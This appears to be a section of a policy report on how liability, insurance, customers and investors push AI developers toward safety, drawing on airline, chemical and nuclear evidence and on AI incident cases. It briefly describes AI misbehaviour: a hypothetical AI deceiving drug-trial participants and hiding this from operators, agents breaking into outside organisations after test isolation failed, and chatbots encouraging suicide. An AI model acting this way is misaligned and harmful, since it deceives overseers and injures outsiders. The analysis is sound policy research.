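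## Liability, insurance, customers and investors

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of its AI safety law, but a court can order the developer to pay for all the harm it caused. Insurers, business customers and investors also lose money when a company's AI fails, so they have reason to ask for precautions. These pressures work best on harm that is frequent and easy to trace, and worst on harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

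### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever harmed them, which can make a company bear the cost of the harm it does to others. For example, the firm that declined to spend $4 million on a precaution would have spent the money if every victim could sue and win full compensation.

A common claim against AI developers is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the injury. If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous advice after its developer skipped a round of tests, for example, the claimant must show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the fault or hold the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that this may be hard to prove because AI models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies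 that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness itself is clear. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts consider both what a reasonable company would do and what companies commonly do when deciding whether a company was careless. If so, a test that OpenAI and Anthropic both run could help a claimant show that a rival was careless to skip it.

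But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage safety work. A company that tests for a danger creates records, and a claimant can use them to show that the company knew about it. That may lead to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Ramakrishnan adds that publishing a model's weights is riskier but may make it easier for a developer to escape blame, because the developer then keeps no record of who used the model in an attack. He suggests that legislatures consider higher damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or to hire independent evaluators.

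### Lawsuits over chatbots

Many of the early cases concern suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of their complaint, they allege that OpenAI brought forward a model's release to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on mental health. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also argued that Raine had been suicidal for years and had broken the terms of service.

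Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. In a December case, the claimant alleges that Microsoft approved the same model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short. If OpenAI did cut them short, it behaved as the race models predict. Claimants look for evidence of such behaviour because it can increase damages, and the evidence can also reach customers and regulators who would otherwise never see it.

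The claims have since widened. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. In two, users say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a case in which parents say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine.

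Two companies changed their products after families sued. Thubron writes that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 because of the Raine case, although it relaxed some other mental-health restrictions a month later. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced new safety features after parents blamed it for their children's deaths, and later agreed to settle several of the cases. Since neither company waited for a verdict, the bad publicity may have mattered as much as the prospect of paying damages. Ramakrishnan cites research that found reputational harm from litigation to be the stronger deterrent.

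The changes may not have been enough. The third October suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life three weeks before he died, and that the chatbot knew his age, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, OpenAI's rule for minors either failed or no longer applied. The family wants children's access restricted until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. If a court agreed, it would in effect require OpenAI to undergo an outside audit.

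Damages in a single case are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. If OpenAI paid $10 million in each of 40 cases, the total would be about 1% of its annualized revenue in August 2026, while a single payment of that size could close a start-up.

### Firms that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a very small firm may have little to fear from a very large claim. If victims always sue and win, a precaution is worth this much to the firm:

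fall in probability × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. It is worth $5 million to society but only $50,000 to a firm with $5 million in assets, so the firm will reject it if it costs more than $50,000.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this situation mathematically, comparing negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under strict liability, care increases with a firm's assets, and firms with very few assets take no care at all. Such firms are also too willing to start dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

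A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the precaution costs $80,000 and cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the firm with $5 million would skip it, because it would lower the firm's expected liability by only 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. Under a negligence rule, if a court counted the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would eliminate the firm's liability and save 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, so the firm would take it.

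### Catastrophes that would bankrupt a giant

Ramakrishnan points out that some AI catastrophes would bankrupt even the richest developers. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and three levels of precaution. The table adds to his example the expected cost to the developer under strict liability and the expected cost to society, both including the cost of the precautions.

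| Precautions | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Society does best with comprehensive precautions, but the developer's cheapest choice is the basic level. Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to do more. That is correct if courts treat the advanced level as reasonable care, because the developer would then pay $50 million for precautions and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic level's expected cost of $60 million. But requiring the comprehensive level could lead to weaker precautions than requiring the advanced level. The developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost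 of $60 million, so it would choose the basic level and accept the risk of being sued.

A large claim may also make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company expecting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and may speed up its research to try to earn enough to survive.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Nobody can collect damages from a bankrupt company, or through courts that a catastrophe has destroyed. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

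In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which would be split among the participants as punitive damages, giving each a further $20 million. Developers who expected such awards would have a reason to prevent catastrophes whose damages they could never pay.

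Weil combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and he was still presenting the three together in February 2026 (Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026). He concedes that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He thinks legislation is the more likely route.

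The calculation also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which is very uncertain. A jury that chose 0.02% instead of 0.2% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. His point is fair, but a regulator can revise a rule if the estimate was wrong, while a company that has paid $2 billion may not get it back.

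Weil accepts that his proposal also works poorly if near misses are rare. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused a small accident first, an award of $2 billion would make developers expect to pay $200 million per system, a tenth of the true risk. To cover the full risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which few developers could pay. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would try to avoid this by linking the award to how closely the two risks are connected.

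Other critics object to strict liability itself. Weil says van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worried in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that it might hinder innovation. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit, so it might withhold useful abilities. In reply, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would help, because a general subsidy would not remove the reason to block particular requests that are usually harmless but occasionally dangerous.

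They also disagree about whether strict liability is necessary. Weil says negligence law cannot hold a developer liable when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as selling a medicine too harmful for anyone to take can be. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. He seems right about ordinary injuries. For catastrophes, the choice between the two rules matters less than whether anybody could pay, and Ramakrishnan himself concludes that developers need legal duties to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. In 2024 he suggested that such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind as models became more dangerous.

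### How insurance could change a company's behaviour

Insurance could make a small firm able to pay for a large accident, and it gives the insurer a reason to care about the firm's precautions. An insurer can influence a company in several steps:

1. Before selling a policy, it asks how the company uses and controls AI, and may require an outside audit.
2. It charges more for a greater risk.
3. It attaches conditions, such as human checks on certain decisions, and may refuse to pay if the company ignored them.
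4. It excludes harms that it cannot price or afford.

Suppose a company has a 3% chance each year of a $10 million accident. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, full cover costs $300,000 a year. If the company installs controls that reduce the chance to 1%, and the insurer can verify them, the premium drops to $100,000. Controls costing $120,000 a year would save the company a net $80,000 a year. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the company has controls, the premium stays the same, and the company gains nothing from installing them because the insurer pays for any accident. In Shavell's model, which includes both cases, insurance can make firms less careful when insurers cannot observe what they do.

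An insurer can check that a filter is in place more easily than it can judge a developer's research on controlling its models. Insurance is therefore a more promising safety incentive for a travel agency's chatbot than for a frontier model.

The firms that most need insurance are the least likely to buy it. If the firm with $5 million in assets insured itself against a $500 million accident, 99% of its premium would cover harm that it could never have paid for itself. Weil would make coverage compulsory for advanced systems and require more of it for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release its model only if it found an insurer or raised enough money to cover itself.

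Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out firms whose products are worth having. If the small firm had a 1% chance each year of causing the $500 million accident, insurance priced at the expected harm would cost $5 million a year, which is everything the firm owns. If its product gave customers $8 million of benefit a year, the benefit would exceed the expected harm, but the firm would still close unless it could charge customers enough to pay for the insurance. Large companies could then face less competition.

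Insurers also have reason to exclude some AI harms. If 10,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and their accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault would affect all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Tomei and colleagues identify shared models as an obstacle to AI insurance for this reason. They suggest that insurers could pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

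If an insurer excludes AI harms from a policy, the company has to pay for them itself. This may make a rich company more careful, but it has no effect on one that couldn't pay the damages anyway. The insurer also no longer has a reason to inspect either company.

Evidence that insurance improves safety comes mainly from fields other than AI. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better insurance rates. They also credit cyber insurers with encouraging better security by charging well-protected firms less and refusing to cover badly protected ones. But Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who treat cybersecurity as an example of the limits of liability and insurance. The roof example is probably a poor guide to frontier AI, because insurers can inspect roofs and learn from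 many years of storm damage.

### What business customers can demand

A business customer can refuse to sign a contract until its supplier agrees to conditions such as a security audit, the right to inspect test results or prompt warning of faults. It may also want an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if the product leads to a legal claim. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales.

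An indemnity makes the supplier pay for harm to the customer's business, which should encourage the supplier to prevent that harm. In Tsoy's model, however, a supplier that took over its customers' existing liability would charge more, and safety would not change. An unlimited indemnity from a firm with $5 million is worth at most $5 million, which gives cautious customers another reason to prefer a large supplier.

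Contracts can lead small suppliers to adopt practices they would otherwise reject. A company with $5 million in revenue would lose money on a $500,000 audit that prevents only $5,000 of losses. But if a bank requires the audit for a contract that would bring in $800,000 of profit, the company gains $300,000 by paying for it. If ten customers accept the same audit, the cost falls to $50,000 per contract. If each customer insists on its own inspection, however, the supplier may be worse off than under a single law. A shared audit could also cover details that a supplier would not want to publish.

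Such demands may partly explain why start-ups in Bessen and colleagues' survey were more likely to have ethics principles if they shared data with a large technology company. But customers press only for protection against harms that worry them, such as leaks of account details, not for tests that protect strangers.

### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

Government buyers can impose safety conditions on a whole industry through their contracts. But in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense wanted the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract by keeping them.

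The department also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Officials can argue that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide how its armed forces use a product. But the threat went further than buying from another supplier, because the label could also make defence contractors stop using Anthropic's models, which could cost the company far more than losing the contract.

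Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract itself, which was about 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. For a supplier with annual revenue of $300 million, the same contract would be two-thirds of that, and refusing would be much harder. The dispute also gives other developers a reason to avoid restrictions that a powerful customer might dislike. Greater government purchasing power will therefore improve safety only if contracting officials want the restrictions.

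### What investors notice

Investors can press for safety when an accident would reduce the value of their shares. Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI project to an investor as

expected profit − λ × uncertainty.

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of profit, which measures how widely profit could vary. The number λ is larger for investors who dislike risk. Suppose a project has an expected profit of $100 million and a standard deviation of $50 million. A safety programme would cost $5 million and reduce the standard deviation to $30 million.

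| Investor's λ | Value without the programme | Value with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $75m | $80m |
| 0.1 | $95m | $92m |

Only the cautious investor wants the programme. Tomei and colleagues argue that λ is low when enthusiasm for AI is high, so investors may ask for the least safety during a boom. The formula counts external harm only if the company expects to pay for it.

Investors need to know about a company's precautions before they can reward them. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures about how companies develop and use AI, so that investors, insurers and customers could compare companies. This would help most with developers that publish little. Disclosure might lead companies to look for fewer problems, as the threat of lawsuits can, unless the disclosures include what the companies tested.

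Share prices cannot easily show whether investors punish the leading AI companies for accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their agents broke into other organisations in 2026. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but losses from AI accidents are small relative to their total value. If an accident took $1 billion off the value of a $2 trillion company, its shares would fall by 0.05%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. The lack of a visible fall would therefore not prove that investors were indifferent, though a loss that small would not worry the company's managers much.

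### Which pressure reaches which firm

The next table ranks the four pressures on each class of firm from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement based on the cases and calculations above, because nobody has measured all four on the same companies.

| Class of firm | Strongest | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, diversified companies | Liability | Customers | Investors | Insurance |
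| Specialised frontier developers | Liability | Customers | Investors | Insurance |
| Smaller developers | Customers | Investors | Insurance | Liability |
| Downstream firms that build products | Customers | Insurance | Liability | Investors |
| Firms that only use AI | Insurance | Liability | Customers | Investors |

Liability is the strongest influence on the large and specialised companies because they have the most assets to lose. OpenAI and Character.AI, for example, changed their products after lawsuits. Customers have the most influence on smaller developers and product builders, since one large contract can decide whether such a firm survives. For a firm that only uses AI, such as an accountant's office, professional insurance is probably the most direct influence. Its insurer can ask about chatbots when the policy is renewed, whereas clients may not know that the firm uses one.

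## Evidence from airlines, chemicals and workplace safety

Airlines, chemical plants and factories have kept records of accidents, injuries and pollution for decades, so researchers can check whether pressure for profit reduces safety and whether industries can regulate themselves. Low profits seem to go with more accidents, at least at smaller airlines. The chemical industry's voluntary code may have prevented accidents in its early years, but there is no sign that it reduced pollution.

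### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. An accident was any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

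An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years.

That comparison also weakens the main rival explanation, that good managers make airlines both safe and profitable. If that explained the pattern, the same airline shouldn't have more accidents after a bad year than after a good one, unless its managers had changed. Accidents can also reduce profits, but Rose limited this problem by using the previous year's margin.

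She then divided the airlines by size. The 15 small ones had fewer than 75,000 departures a year, and the six large ones had more than 225,000. The table uses her estimates to show what follows a five-point fall in an airline's margin. "Incidents" are hazards that did not end in serious harm.

| Airlines | Change in accidents, 1957–86 | Change in reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +15% | +23% |
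| Medium | +9% | +15% |
| Large | +3% (may be chance) | −4% |

The differences in accident figures between the three groups could be chance, so they can't establish on their own that size matters. Incidents were almost 30 times as common, which makes the incident figures enough to show that it does. But airlines have some choice about which incidents to report. If struggling airlines reported fewer of them, the true effect of low profits would be larger than it appears in the table.

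Rose offers two explanations for the difference. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects airlines, may watch them more closely. Rose had to leave out commuter airlines for lack of data, so even the small airlines in her study were among the larger ones in the industry.

Competition by itself did not have the same effect. The United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, so this is evidence that an industry can compete harder without becoming more dangerous when a regulator sets minimum safety standards.

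BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. On a simple reading of Rose, an airline far below its goal should have been among the most dangerous. Both results can be true because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far its profits were from its goal. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would be enough to reach the goal.

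### Earnings forecasts and private-equity buyouts

Workplace injuries show a similar pattern. In 2017 the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates were higher at American companies that had barely met stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had missed the forecasts or beaten them comfortably. The companies that had barely met forecasts also tended to have heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which suggests that managers had increased workloads and cut spending to reach the forecasts.

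Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries. They would be expected to under the rival explanation that strong demand raises both profits and injuries because people work longer hours to fill orders.

Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw reported in 2021 that injury rates fell substantially, and stayed lower, at workplaces whose publicly traded parent company had been bought out by private-equity firms. They found no such change when the company had been privately owned before the buyout. The decline at formerly public companies may seem surprising, because private-equity owners want a high return and usually load the company with debt, which might be expected to increase injuries.

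Both types of buyout bring in profit-seeking owners, but only buyouts of public companies free managers from quarterly forecasts. The harm may therefore come from having to reach a particular figure by a particular date, rather than from seeking profit in general. New owners could replace old machinery or close dangerous workplaces after either type of buyout, so those changes seem unlikely to explain the difference. A developer that lists its shares, as Anthropic planned to do in November 2026, exposes itself to this kind of pressure, although its founders' control of the votes may reduce it.

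### Which companies joined Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

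The code required companies to adopt certain practices but didn't set the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to work on reducing its waste but chose its own target. Each member also graded its own progress and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade. One of its board members said the approach relied on gentle persuasion without tough enforcement behind it.

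In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could follow members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

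Large firms were more likely to join, as were firms that made mostly chemicals and firms whose names or brands business students recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members' plants also polluted more than similar plants elsewhere, and members tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. A company with a poor record may join because it can learn the most from other members, or because membership makes it look better.

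### Pollution and accidents under the same code

The industry cut its toxic emissions by almost half over the period, but progress sped up mainly among non-members. After 1990, other things being equal, the average non-member's yearly reduction in emissions increased by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about two for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

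The researchers do not claim that membership made companies worse. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, or may already have made the cheapest improvements. When the researchers compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that this second comparison was too weak to be conclusive. Few plants changed status, and the figures King and Lenox used to estimate changes in output were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

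Their own method accounts for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has more reason to join Responsible Care, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure doesn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, the programme is probably the cause. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

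In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, most of the difference between members and non-members disappeared under this method, so it was mainly due to which companies joined. The remaining effect of membership on pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. In the final 2013 analysis, which covered more plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%, or about four years' worth of the industry's average reduction. The estimated effect depends on the sample and method, but neither version shows that the programme reduced pollution on average.

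The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When the researchers matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. The true effect is very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year across the industry.

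A company's own interests could explain why one code had such different results. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and makes the news that evening. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, often slowly, and few of them can tell which plant it came from. In terms of the $4 million example, the company bears a much larger share of the harm from an explosion than from pollution.

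### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care had no outside checks in its first years. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

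From 2005, every member had to hire an independent, accredited auditor to inspect its headquarters and plants, and had to renew its certificate every three years. Researchers could then test the rule's effect by comparing members before and after 2005 with chemical companies that the rule did not affect.

The final version of *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* used records from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. In the draft, Li and colleagues suggested that companies prevent accidents in their own interest, so an auditor has little to add. But they also found that the programme's members as a whole no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies after 1995. Either the programme's benefit was confined to its early years or the rest of the industry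 had caught up.

The effect on pollution is less clear. A preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that members' emissions fell slightly after certification compared with other plants', but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Li and colleagues, two of whom worked on both studies, describe this research as evidence that members reduced pollution more once auditors arrived, which is a firmer conclusion than the draft supports.

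A likely reason for the modest results is that the auditors certified a company's management system rather than its emissions. A plant could pass if it had set goals, assigned responsibility and shown some progress, even if it still polluted more than its competitors. Government rules also grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002 according to Vidovic and colleagues, so other companies had to do much of the same work anyway.

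### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

American nuclear operators took a stricter approach. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that evaluates their plants. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who have a reason to care about the safety of the plants they inspect because another serious accident could lead the government to restrict every plant in the country.

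A poorly rated plant faces pressure from other operators, its insurer and its regulator. The institute shares its ratings with the heads of the other companies, which embarrasses the worst performers. The operators also insure one another through a mutual company that requires them to belong to the institute and considers its ratings, so a bad inspection can cost an operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

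The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Nobody has measured this effect the way King and Lenox measured the effect of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Either change could explain much of the improvement.

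The institute also had the advantage of dealing with few companies. Regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a rival. King later named two features of effective programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and clear, impartial checks on whether members comply. The nuclear institute had both, and Responsible Care had neither in any strong form before 2005.

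### What carries over to AI

How far these findings apply to AI depends on the type of harm. The table compares seven types on four questions, and the answers are judgements rather than measurements.

| Harm | Can outsiders see it? | How soon does it appear? | Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Do inspectors know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | Yes | At once | Partly | Mostly |
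| Chemical accidents | Yes | At once | Yes, if large | Mostly |
| Chemical pollution | Only with measurements | Often after years | Partly | Yes |
| Injuries at work | Seldom, but staff can | Usually at once | Rarely | Yes |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Within hours or days | Very much | Mostly |
| Everyday AI errors | Customers often can | Within hours or weeks | Rarely | Partly |
| AI catastrophe | Yes, but perhaps not the warning signs | Unknown | Probably | Not reliably |

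Everyday AI errors are most like workplace injuries, so the studies of random inspections in California and of earnings forecasts are most relevant to firms such as the travel agencies. Managers at these firms might check their chatbots less near the end of a quarter.

An AI catastrophe would be as visible as Bhopal, but preventing one is more like controlling pollution. Outsiders can't see whether a developer has done the work, most of the benefit goes to other people, and a company that does it badly may suffer no consequences for years. The evidence from Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary code is least likely to work under these conditions. If anything, AI safety work is harder to check than pollution control, since an inspector can at least measure what comes out of a chimney.

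A shared reputation gives companies only a limited incentive to improve safety. It gave chemical companies a reason to create Responsible Care, but King and Lenox note that a trade association can defend its members' reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. AI developers also share only part of their reputation. If one company's agents break into a customer's computers, that company may lose some business to a competitor, but a disaster on the scale of Bhopal would probably bring new laws for all of them.

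The chemical industry's record is also a reason to be cautious about AI developers' voluntary commitments. Signing one is weak evidence that a company is safe, since dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join their industry's voluntary program. Passing an audit may also be weak evidence if auditors check only whether a company has controls and follows them, as those under the White House accord may do. A developer could pass such an audit while its models remained dangerous, just as a certified chemical plant could keep polluting.

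Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few in number. But they compete fiercely, they have no mutual insurer that reacts to a poor inspection, and no American regulator oversees them with experience like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's in deciding when to close a plant. Experts from rival developers could inspect one another's models, as nuclear staff inspect one another's reactors, but they would also see trade secrets. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI avoid that problem because they don't work for a competitor.

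Rose suggests that extra safety enforcement could concentrate on small and medium-sized airlines, where low profits seem to harm safety most. The three states' frontier AI laws do the reverse and reserve their main fines for large developers. Exempting small developers from these fines makes more sense than a similar exemption would in aviation, because a small developer's model is usually less capable than a frontier model, while a small airline's crash can kill as many people as a large airline's. But the exemption looks riskier for a small developer that is short of money.

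Researchers may also struggle to detect such patterns in AI. Rose's data included almost 1,000 accidents over 30 years, which was still too few to establish from accidents alone that small airlines differed from large ones. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions in the same way. AI developers don't have to publish comparable figures on the harm their models cause, so nobody could yet run the same test on the companies that signed the White House accord.

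## Incidents, and the argument that society becomes vulnerable

Two incident databases are AI's closest equivalent to the chemical industry's emissions records. They are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous, but individual cases from 2025 and 2026 show developers harming outsiders after a safety practice failed. It is harder to establish whether this makes society vulnerable, because most of the damage was small.

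### Counts without a measure of use

The AI Incident Database, whose editors check each report that AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Until 2022 the yearly number had stayed below 100. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the figures depend heavily on the collection method.

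The first database's count grew by 55% in a year. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. If they used it only 20% more, incidents per use grew by 29%. Rose could divide airline accidents by departures, but AI has no comparable measure of use, so the counts cannot show that AI is becoming less safe.

Counts also rise when more people look for incidents, and the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Many incidents have no clear connection to a developer's precautions. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans they were in a relationship with him. The account doesn't identify the AI tool, so readers can't tell from it whether the tool's developer had skipped a safety practice.

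In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, the share of companies reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those companies, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the 50% figure comes from only about 40 companies. The steady 8% is mild evidence against a sharp deterioration, at least among companies that use AI, but the survey doesn't cover harm to people outside those companies.

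### Four cases

Single cases are more useful for the argument because they can connect a harm with a particular practice.

| Case | Outsiders affected | Practice that was missing or failed | Main known cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | People the posts abused | Filters, which xAI had relaxed | Temporary suspension of Grok's text replies |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A company of about 200 people | Isolation and monitoring of a test | Paused training, lawsuits |
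| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Three unnamed organisations | Isolation of tests, review of records | Paused testing and some training |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australian government | Monitoring, prompt reporting | An apology and new precautions |

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users on the social network X. In July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters, users got it to produce antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler. Screenshots spread within hours. xAI removed the posts, suspended Grok's text replies for a time and acknowledged that the incident was serious. Stanford HAI mentions no fine or compensation. xAI described the incident as a failure of its content controls, while critics said that weakening the filters had made the harm predictable. The critics' explanation is more convincing because the trouble followed a deliberate change. xAI may also have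 expected the change to attract users who wanted a blunter chatbot, and the people Grok abused were not necessarily users.

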